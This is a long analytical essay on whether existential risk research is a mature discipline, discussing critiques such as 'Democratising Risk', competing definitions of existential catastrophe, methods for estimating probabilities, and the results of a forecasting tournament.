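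Currie models the field on what the biologist Michael Soulé called a crisis discipline. Conservation biologists and cancer researchers draw on whatever expertise helps them reach a goal, and Soulé accepted that conservationists may have to give advice before they are comfortable with the evidence. Currie also admires palaeontologists and archaeologists for learning a lot from scarce evidence by combining many methods and telling speculative stories they can then test. Currie calls a science "well adapted" when its incentives encourage the kind of work its problems require.

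### Disciplines or incentives?

Whether this is an argument against disciplines depends on which incentives a new discipline would change. Currie lists ten sources of scientific conservatism, summarised in the first two columns of the table below. The last column is a judgment about what would probably happen if existential risk studies had its own departments and journals.

| Source of caution | How it discourages unusual work | Likely effect of a separate discipline |
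|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Success depends on pleasing peers | Different peers, same pressure |
| Centralised funding | Favours large, safe projects | Little change |
| Uniform publishing standards | Researchers aim for the results that journals accept | Improvement, if new journals set wider standards |
| Public attention | Fear of overreaction or lost trust | Little change |
| Crowded job market | People choose the safest topics | Unclear: more posts, but also more graduates |
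| Success criteria fixed in advance | Exploratory work is hard to fund | Little change |
| Disciplinary focus | Work across disciplines harms careers | Better for work within the new field, worse for work beyond it |
| Informal gatekeeping | Radical ideas damage reputations | The subject becomes respectable, but its dissenters may not |
| Institutionalised teaching | Students absorb a tacit consensus | Worse |
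| Differences between labs | Cautious labs may pass on their habits more easily | Unclear |

Most of the pressures come from how universities and funders treat all scientists, including those in fields that are not disciplines. A philosopher and a climate scientist who study existential risk together still need jobs in their home departments, where colleagues may give them little credit for the joint work. They would not have this problem in a department of existential risk research.

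Teaching is harder to judge, because a discipline needs to train successors, but its students also learn which questions established researchers consider legitimate. If a small field standardised its courses early, students could come to treat its founders' guesses as common knowledge. But teaching and journals also help researchers remember what others have tried, and Currie's own account implies that "hot", or wide-ranging, searches can be wasted without such a record.

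Currie's examples also suggest that disciplines can be creative. One of his examples of a science becoming more creative comes from palaeontology, an established discipline. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups. In 2017 Matthew Baron and colleagues reanalysed a wide range of characteristics and drew the basic division differently. Critics' analysis produced the old family tree again, but with only very weak support, which reopened many questions about early dinosaurs.

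The reforms that Currie mentions include grants for exploratory research from the US National Science Foundation, trials of other ways to allocate funding, and *PLOS ONE*'s policy of publishing any result that reviewers judge methodologically sound. None of these requires abolishing or avoiding disciplines, and Currie calls existential risk research "an emerging discipline". In the CRASSH interview *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*, Currie said that real engagement across disciplines is often extremely difficult but that there is plenty of room for it "with the right organization and people". Currie's argument is therefore mainly about incentives, though Currie also warns against settling too early on what to teach.

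Other researchers want openness for broader reasons than creative problem-solving. After a workshop in May 2023, participants from several institutions issued the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which calls for diverse methods, approaches and perspectives and for constructive disagreement. The signatories acknowledged that the field had not yet achieved this. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) had already called for the field to diversify. Such pluralism doesn't rule out a discipline either, since English literature is a discipline and is pluralistic in this way.

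### Judging by results

Someone who only wants to prevent catastrophes has no reason to value a discipline for its own sake. On this view, if ten specialists in a computer science department can reduce the danger from AI more than ten generalists at a centre for existential risk, the specialists should get the money. Currie applies a similar standard in the idea of a well-adapted science, judging academic arrangements by whether they produce what people want from the research.

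Effective altruists often organise their work by "cause area", such as AI or engineered pandemics. The essay *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises this habit and gives the example of a summer research fellowship run by the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. The organisers sorted the fellows into groups for AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and everything else.

Researchers have good reasons to specialise in a single risk. A biosecurity researcher can test whether a screening system catches orders for dangerous DNA, and an AI safety researcher can test whether a training method makes a model less deceptive. A general theory of existential risk is much harder to test. Specialised fields can also use the institutions of larger ones. Students can work on AI safety within a computer science degree and still get a job as a computer scientist if their project fails.

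AI safety may have become a discipline before existential risk studies as a whole did. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone trace its path from Alan Turing's speculations to an academic discipline. By the stricter institutional tests, though, it looks more like a specialism within computer science. The label hardly matters to someone who judges by results, because researchers could turn a speculative worry into technical problems without first agreeing on a general science of catastrophe.

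The usual reply is that specialists will miss how risks interact. CSER (2024), introducing a statement of principles signed by its researchers, pointed to Covid-19 as a catastrophe whose cascading effects can leave people less able to deal with other problems, such as inequality and political polarisation. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) warns against handling climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction and military AI separately. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* argues that asking which existential risk is biggest makes sense only if people treat the risks as nearly independent.

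Treating risks as independent can distort estimates, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a great-power war has a 10 per cent chance this century, and an engineered pandemic has a 10 per cent chance without a war but a 50 per cent chance with one. The overall chance of a pandemic is then 14 per cent, with 5 points from futures with a war and 9 from futures without one. A biosecurity specialist who assumed peace would estimate 10 per cent and miss that preventing the war also prevents some pandemics. The chance of both disasters is 5 per cent, five times the 1 per cent found by multiplying the two 10 per cent figures.

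The reply makes a convincing case for some research across fields, but it doesn't establish how much is needed or that such research requires a discipline. If war barely changed the chance of a pandemic, the specialist's estimate would be nearly right. Experts can also share ideas without a common field, as the nuclear winter researchers did when they drew on work about asteroid impacts. But relying on specialists to notice such connections by chance would be unwise, especially when their jobs and funding give them little reason to look.

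A sensible compromise would be to leave most technical work to specialised fields and have a smaller group study how the dangers and the precautions against them affect each other. That group would need enough continuity to build on its own results and enough contact with specialists to get the details right, but it might not need a department in every university.

Judging by results is also difficult, because the result people care about most is hard to observe. A specialist can count the dangerous DNA orders that a screening system catches, but not the pandemics it prevents. If customers whose orders are blocked buy from a company that doesn't screen, the count could rise while the danger stays the same.

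## The criticism that the field's values and methods are not fit for purpose

Judging the field by its results requires deciding which futures would count as a loss. In 2021 two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER, argued that the field had been making this decision on everyone else's behalf. Their paper, *Democratising Risk*, accepts that somebody should study existential risk, but argues that the usual definitions and methods depend on the ethics of a small group, and that governments could make a catastrophe more likely by following the resulting advice. Some of their objections concern the quality of the research, and so the field's maturity. Others would apply even if the research were excellent, because they concern who gets to decide which risks humanity takes.

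### The techno-utopian approach

The criticism is aimed at what Cremer and Kemp call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Someone who holds all three views will think that a technologically advanced future could contain an enormous amount of value. Bostrom, for example, has estimated that our descendants could run 10^38 simulated minds per century in our supercluster of galaxies. On this view, failing to reach such a future would be an existential catastrophe, and the duty to prevent it would be overwhelming and might justify exceptional measures.

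Some colleagues who read drafts told Cremer and Kemp that no such approach existed, or that it wasn't dominant. The paper presents it as an ideal type, a simplified picture that no individual author has to match in full. As evidence of its influence, the paper gives 1,046 citations for Bostrom's articles of 2002 and 2013, compared with 24 for the 2018 article by Liu, Lauta and Maas, which distinguished hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The comparison isn't very fair, because the newer article had only three years to attract citations, and people also cite work they disagree with. The label fits the founders and the best-known popular books much better than it fits the systems researchers, some of whom were Kemp's colleagues at CSER.

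### A definition that depends on what people value

In 2013 Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He explained "desirable" in terms of technological maturity, roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, if people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree.

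Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk more neutrally, as one that threatens "humanity's longterm potential". Ord leaves open what that potential is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what it consists of. They concede that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so work on preventing it can start before the philosophical questions are settled. The disagreements begin with cases such as a permanent return to life without farming, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe but someone who mainly values freedom or equality might not.

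Suppose, with invented figures, that two researchers agree there is a 2 per cent chance of extinction this century and a separate 10 per cent chance that technology stalls for good. If only one counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, that researcher will report an existential risk of 12 per cent and the other will report 2 per cent. A reader who sees only the totals will think they disagree about the facts. Journalists have shown a similar confusion by repeatedly reporting Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction.

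This objection still stands. It concerns the field's maturity, because members of a discipline need to be able to use its terms in the same way. Researchers can fix the problem fairly easily by reporting the chance of extinction separately and explaining what else they are counting.

The complaint that the field's ethics are unrepresentative is weaker as a criticism of research. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group than total utilitarians, but they accept that unpopular views can be right. A commenter on their Effective Altruism Forum post argued that people with different ethics can specialise. Because longtermists care unusually strongly about one tiny field, and people with other views dominate nearly every other part of life, the commenter suggested that everyone may do better if longtermists keep a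 large share of that field. Another commenter answered that this works less well for policies that affect everyone, such as worldwide surveillance. The first replied that a niche group can't dominate policy in a democracy, because governments have to deal with many other interests.

Unusual values needn't distort an estimate. People with different moral views can count the same craters and arrive at the same rate of asteroid impacts. Philosophers of science challenge this separation of values from estimates with the argument from inductive risk. Scientists who accept a conclusion might be wrong, so how much evidence they should require depends partly on how bad the mistake would be, which is a value judgment. Hicks (2020), in *Comment*, describes this as perhaps the most common argument against the ideal of value-free science.

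A popular proposal is that scientists can keep values out of their work by reporting only probabilities and letting others decide what to conclude. *Reply to MacGillivray*, a commentary by Hicks and two colleagues, responds that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs whether or not anyone finally accepts a conclusion. Somebody has to decide, for instance, which scenarios to model and when to stop looking for evidence. Through such choices, values can affect an estimate of the danger from a technology that doesn't exist yet much more than they can affect a crater count.

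### Hazard lists and long odds

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, treats risk as a combination of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and people's responses. Cremer and Kemp object that most books on existential risk just list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. They would rather ask how much a given event, in a given state of the world, adds to the overall chance of extinction.

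The critics' best example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying looks fairly harmless as a hazard by itself. But if a nuclear war or solar flare stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been masking would arrive all at once, on top of the first disaster. This danger has no obvious place in a list of hazards. The criticism is a good one, and it concerns the field's maturity, because better methods already existed in neighbouring fields. It applied less to the systems researchers, who had started using some of these methods before 2021.

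The same critics argue that hazard lists favour speculative dangers, because scientists know enough about climate change to debate whether it could kill everyone, while nobody can rule out every story about how AI might. Ord himself calls the case for AI the most speculative among the major risks in his book. The criticism is a fair warning against speculating beyond the evidence, but using it to set priorities would put every new technology at the bottom of the list until it had done some damage. The AI example is also dated, because researchers can now test working AI systems for dangerous abilities rather than relying entirely on imagination.

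Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a technology. The field's leading writers often recommend developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and Cremer and Kemp ask why this would be easier than a ban. They give weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses of such techniques seems to have held back further research.

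A commenter on Cremer and Kemp's forum post found this hope hard to reconcile with their fear of global governance, since the United States, China and Russia seem unlikely to give up a powerful technology unless some body enforces the commitment on all of them. The accusation also no longer fits the whole field, since in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

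The paper also criticises the use of expected value. Cremer and Kemp quote a figure from Bostrom, a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people will come to exist. By that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10^−20) has an expected gain of 10^54 × 0.01 × 10^−20, or 10^32 lives. No programme to help people alive today could match that expected gain.

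The same arithmetic would make people very easy to cheat. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a man who says he is a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But if the prize is large enough, even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet, so by this arithmetic he should hand it over.

Bostrom wrote this version of the story himself, so the field's founders can hardly have overlooked the problem. It has no easy solution, because a rule of ignoring all small probabilities would also imply that people needn't wear a seat belt on a short drive. Many researchers reply that the question doesn't arise for AI, because the danger this century is large enough to worry about without any astronomical numbers. Cremer and Kemp say this only sidesteps the problem. I think it is a stronger reply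 than they allow for any hazard with a well-supported probability of several per cent, since concern for living people is then enough.

 But the reply puts all the weight on the probability estimates, many of which are little more than educated guesses.

### When the response does the harm

Response risk is the chance that measures taken against a danger will themselves cause harm. Several of Cremer and Kemp's examples come from national security. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to underpin a vast surveillance network. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons and to build unprecedented secrecy around its military and intelligence services. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments had more emergency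 powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

The nuclear case is the most relevant, because it involves a real existential threat and a response that made a democracy less open without clearly making it safer. But none of these examples shows academics causing the harm. A better example comes from a 2024 statement in which CSER recalled that eminent academics once helped to mobilise social movements around a mistaken forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve. Others warned that humanity would "degenerate". The campaigns that followed did terrible harm to people considered unfit to make their own decisions about having children.

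The fiercest argument about response risk is about Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom asks what humanity could do if an invention made it easy for a few people to devastate civilisation. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could intervene in time. Cremer and Kemp write that the paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems".

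Commenters on Cremer and Kemp's forum post objected that Bostrom makes a conditional argument, says he isn't sure the hypothesis is true, and discusses at length how despots might abuse such a system. Cremer answered that what matters is how readers take the idea. Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk and a popular article.

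The commenters are right that the quoted sentence leaves out the condition on which Bostrom's proposal depends. But *Democratising Risk* mentions the condition later, and notes in a footnote that some people read the proposal as speculation. Cremer's answer supports a more careful claim, that anyone who advises policymakers should expect them to use the advice without its caveats. Another commenter rightly said that influential texts shouldn't claim both the freedom of philosophy and the authority of policy advice.

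One reply to Cremer and Kemp noted that governments used emergency powers during Covid-19 to confine whole populations to their homes. The restrictions were extraordinary, but they seem to have saved many lives and were often popular. So emergency powers can do good, and voters can't always be relied on to resist them.

*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) examines what might happen if governments treated existential risk as a security problem. It starts from securitisation theory, which describes how leaders justify measures that normal politics would not allow by presenting something as a threat to the survival of what people value. The political scientist Nathan Sears had proposed applying this logic to humanity as a whole. Hobson and Corry object that "humanity" sounds like a single thing to protect, but people differ in how exposed they are to danger and how much they contribute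 to it, and powerful groups have often decided who counts as fully human. They also argue that a threat is usually direct and close, whereas a risk can be remote and uncertain, so an emergency based on risk might never end.

Their main fear is that a "global security elite" would extend the existing hierarchy between states while claiming to act for everyone. They leave open whether existential security might instead bring necessary collective action. They don't document a case of the harm they predict, so their argument is a warning to take into account rather than evidence that the field has extended anyone's power. The warning applies much more to a worldwide system to stop individuals from building a weapon, which would need a great deal of power over them, than to storing food or looking for asteroids, which require no emergency powers.

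### The argument about ideological roots

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the criticism of the field's values further. Torres had co-written the history of the field's three waves and worked with Kemp on an early draft of *Democratising Risk*, so this critique is not entirely independent of that paper. Gebru and Torres group seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their systems already do to marginalised people.

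Transhumanism does have a historical connection to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But a claim isn't false because of who first made it. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists too, and their methods still work. The acronym also groups people who want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible with people who want to ban it, and it hardly applies to a CSER researcher who studies volcanoes and has never been a transhumanist.

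This criticism therefore doesn't show that the field's findings are wrong. But it gives outsiders a reason to ask who benefits when researchers draw attention to distant dangers, which is a question about influence. An official could accept every estimate in a report on AI and still want to hear from people harmed by existing AI systems.

### Four remedies and what followed

Cremer and Kemp end with four recommendations:

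1. Analyse the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.
2. State the moral and factual assumptions behind each analysis.
3. Learn from newer methods of risk assessment in climate science and disaster research.
4. Bring in people who think differently, and let citizens judge the field's policy proposals.

The first three would make the research more mature, and researchers could adopt them without anyone's permission. The fourth is mostly about influence. To support it, the paper cites theoretical work suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of individually better experts, and evidence that democracies prevent famines. The paper recommends that deliberative assemblies consider policies before a wider group of citizens approves them.

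A critic on the forum pointed out that Cremer and Kemp don't discuss how to include future generations, who can't vote. Another argued that a system that counts only living people is itself in a sense undemocratic if many more people are still to come. The proposal also doesn't settle who would convene an assembly for a worldwide danger, or what should happen if its members chose to ignore the danger. These problems with the mechanism don't undermine the principle that people who will bear a risk should have some say over it.

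The paper's reception raised a separate concern about maturity. Cremer and Kemp wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders and, in particular, losing money from Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest donors. Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) describes the field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" (effective altruists).

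Several funders said publicly that they would not punish such criticism, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, offered to help pay for more of it. Cremer agreed that there was too little evidence to justify the scholars' fear, but said that they had acted on it anyway. At least one other commenter reported hearing similar warnings from several people. Even if funders are entirely tolerant, researchers who expect to be punished may never write critical papers.

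In March 2024 CSER published a statement of principles with 27 signatories, including Kemp, Ord, Rees, Tallinn and Price. Kemp co-wrote the 2021 paper and Ord was one of its main targets, which suggests that the principles, at least, had become uncontroversial. The signatories call for high standards of openness and accountability in evidence and reasoning, and warn that a misguided response can do harm. They want scientific methods and peer review to identify and measure new threats, but insist that "everyone must have a say in how society responds". This is close to the separation between risk analysis and ethics that the 2021 paper recommended.

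The statement does not address expected value or how to define an existential risk. It also sets no targets and assigns nobody to check compliance, so a signatory could carry on as before without clearly breaking it. When *Democratising Risk* reappeared that September as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Cremer and Kemp's opening summary still described the field as "currently dominated" by the techno-utopian approach.

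## Whether researchers share definitions and methods

Krishnan's criteria for a discipline include having its own concepts, terminology and methods. Existential risk research has each of these to some degree. Researchers broadly agree on the kind of event they study but disagree about which events qualify, and they often rely on estimates that some of their colleagues consider badly made.

### When a catastrophe counts as existential

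The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simplest definition, which counts only human extinction, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. Bostrom's 2013 definition avoids this problem by specifying "premature" extinction. It also covers "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans alone. If intelligent machines replaced humanity and built a flourishing civilisation, Bostrom's definition might not count this as an existential catastrophe, even though every human would be dead. Under Ord's definition, which refers to humanity's long-term potential, the answer would depend on whether the machines count as humanity's heirs.

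The Future of Life Institute's website has used a more concrete description of existential risk, which includes disasters that kill much of the world's population and leave the survivors unable to rebuild society to current living standards. Its benchmark is the present, while Bostrom and Ord's is what humanity might one day become.

Suppose that a collapse of the world's food supply kills 30 per cent of people, or about 2.4 billion. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens to the survivors, and sometimes on whose definition one uses:

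| What happens afterwards | Bostrom (2013) | Ord | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery within two centuries | No | No | No |
| Living standards recover, but technology never advances again | Yes | Depends on what humanity's potential includes | No |
| Survivors never return to farming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living standards recover under a permanent world dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

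Nobody could fill in this table during the collapse without knowing the next few centuries of history. The collapse might be an existential risk at the time, because the loss could be permanent, and still turn out to be a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. The term "existential risk" is therefore more useful for deciding what to prevent than for classifying what has happened.

All four versions of the collapse are global catastrophes by any common threshold, but smaller disasters are harder to classify because the thresholds differ. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) contrasts Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of 10 million deaths with the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, so it met the first threshold but fell well short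 of the second.

Specialists also use thresholds that suit their own hazard. Two climate scientists call warming of more than 3°C catastrophic, while Baum suggests 100 metres as the diameter at which an asteroid might cause a global catastrophe. Researchers on food security have defined a "global catastrophic food failure" as a worldwide shortfall of at least 5 per cent over a period of years. These thresholds are practical, because an astronomer can measure an asteroid more easily than predict how many people it would kill. But comparing the resulting risks requires converting them into deaths or some other common unit.

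### How researchers use the two terms

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, examined how authors use the field's two main terms. They found 3,437 documents in the OpenAlex database that mention either term. They then grouped the documents by how many references they shared, discarded irrelevant groups and read the most prominent works in the rest.

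Authors use "existential risk" loosely. Some mean a danger to a single patient or an industry. In most pandemic research, the phrase is a general term for something very bad. In most AI research, it means human extinction, and researchers usually don't distinguish extinction from other existential or global catastrophes. Only two documents in the climate group explored what an existential risk from climate change would be, and one of them included threats to the survival and basic needs of an individual or a community.

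By contrast, authors almost always use "global catastrophic risk" in roughly the sense used in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book. Jehn and colleagues therefore recommend it as the field's main term, with existential risk as a special case. This would make the research easier to find. But Jehn and colleagues also describe the 2008 definition as perhaps the vaguest available, so two authors can both follow it and still disagree about whether the 1918 pandemic qualifies. Authors may use the term consistently mainly because few people outside the field use it.

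Even specialists don't always distinguish existential catastrophe from global catastrophe. In a newsletter about estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, Baum described it as "roughly synonymous with global catastrophe". In 2023, Torres compared five definitions of existential risk and proposed choosing among them according to context. That is reasonable for explaining the subject to the public, but it works less well for estimates, which readers can compare only if they refer to the same event.

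### Ten ways to estimate a probability

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) is the most thorough examination of the field's estimates. It collects 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard and assesses ten methods, including a few that nobody had yet applied to existential risk. The methods fall into four groups.

Analytical methods start from general reasoning rather than evidence about a particular danger. The doomsday argument is the best-known example. People have used versions of it to put the chance of human extinction at anything from below 2.5 per cent within 5,100 years to 20 per cent within a century.

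Modelling methods use observations to estimate quantities that researchers can't observe directly. The simplest method is to count past eruptions or asteroid impacts and assume that the rate will continue. This can be misleading when the record is short. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting Earth each year, there is a 67 per cent chance that a century of records will contain no impact. The risk analyst Gordon Woo suggests that researchers should also learn from near misses.

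Researchers can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby did this for the risk that laboratory research on influenza might start a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same simple model, but his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

Fault trees extend this idea by tracing a disaster back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bayesian networks also account for how one failure can make another more likely. In an invented example, one year in ten brings a severe nuclear crisis. In a crisis year, there is a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance that officials would believe it. In a calm year, the figures are 5 and 1 per cent. Multiplying the averages, as in a simple fault tree, gives an annual chance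 of about 0.12 per cent that officials believe a false alarm. A Bayesian network that accounts for the crisis gives about 0.25 per cent.

Researchers can also adapt large scientific models, such as climate models. These make good use of evidence, but most were not designed to study the most extreme outcomes.

The remaining families depend on people's judgment. Subjective methods range from one expert's guess to a survey average. About 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on such opinion, including every source on AI.

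Structured methods are meant to improve experts' opinions or combine them more carefully. In the Delphi technique, experts answer a question, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. An interviewer can also help experts think through a question they would rather dismiss. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, some denied that it could happen. After he asked what properties such a disease would need, only one still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health agencies would always stop it in time.

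Two other structured methods are to give more weight to people with good track records and to let people bet on the answer. A drawback of betting on human extinction is that nobody could collect their winnings afterwards.

Beard and colleagues rated each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well it uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports what researchers don't know. Accessibility is whether a small research group could use it, and utility is whether the results are credible and help people to set priorities. Beard and Hobson (2024) reprinted the review, with these ratings, in *An Anthology of Global Risk*:

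| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
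| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal, and the reviewers were less sure of several of the "medium" ones. A small group's informal judgment is also close to one of the methods rated poorly in the table. But it is plausible that the methods small teams can use most easily tend to produce the weakest results, which is the table's main pattern.

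Their most serious criticism concerns how researchers apply the methods. They found that researchers often repeat badly made estimates when better ones exist. For example, existential risk researchers widely cite a supervolcano eruption rate that is higher than most other estimates and that volcanologists often consider pessimistic. Many authors also give a number without explaining their reasoning or how unsure they are, although including this would take little extra work. The reviewers attribute this to concern about reputation, because admitting uncertainty can make an author look less credible and showing the reasoning makes mistakes easier to find.

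This is evidence of immaturity, but the response to the review is more encouraging. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) replied in the same journal that quick estimates can hide flaws, and that researchers also need to judge when a careful analysis is worth the effort. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) replied in turn, accepting a trade-off between rigour and accessibility but arguing that the field could easily improve on both. Researchers are criticising each other's methods in print, which is much of what a discipline requires, even if the criticism hasn't yet changed common practice.

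### One hazard at a time, or the whole system

The review covers how likely a hazard is and mostly leaves out how much harm it would do. Separating the two suits researchers who assess one hazard at a time, as Ord does in *The Precipice*, better than it suits the systems researchers, who also study vulnerability and exposure.

Research on volcanoes shows how much the choice can matter. Someone who lists hazards will probably rank eruptions by size and worry most about supervolcanoes. Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole, whose work Beard and Hobson include in their anthology, instead plotted active volcanoes alongside the bottlenecks of world trade and manufacturing. They found that a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could cause global harm. Most of the danger would come from having so much vital infrastructure nearby.

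The two approaches can also lead people to interpret the same evidence differently. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Baum objects that early humans didn't depend on power grids and international trade, so their survival is weaker evidence of how a modern civilisation would cope. But early humans also lacked vaccines and food stores, so the objection makes the estimate less certain without showing that it is too low.

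Analysing hazard, vulnerability and exposure together is better in principle but makes risk much harder to quantify, because each added factor needs its own evidence and the factors affect each other. In 2020 Beard and colleagues wrote that assessments combining the likelihood of disasters with the resilience of global systems were at an early stage. Researchers who need a single probability still tend to assess hazards individually and ask experts for their opinions.

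### The forecasting tournament

The most ambitious attempt to improve on such opinions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 forecasters, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

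The forecasters first made predictions alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and in the fourth and final stage saw another team's forecasts and arguments. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They used the second reward as a substitute for rewarding accuracy, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes.

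In its summary of the results, Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute reported these median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for others, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as evidence about each danger.

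*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The format may partly explain this. In comments on the announcement, several participants recalled slow written exchanges, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for feedback. But the participants were well informed and had a financial reason to persuade each other, so their failure suggests that they had little evidence that both sides considered decisive.

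The sample also makes the results hard to generalise. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and roughly half the experts dropped out. The wording of questions can also affect estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in…") than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more experience with the subject or with probabilities, but nobody had tested this yet.

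By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, but the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

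Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that trends would continue.

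The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would help show whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found no significant link between people's accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. The experts' better record on AI progress removes one reason to dismiss their worries. But someone can correctly expect AI to advance quickly and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030.

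### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but think it gave governments no basis for action. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they begin with the principle that a legitimate government owes people reasons they could accept when it restricts their freedom. It therefore needs to explain any probability it relies on.

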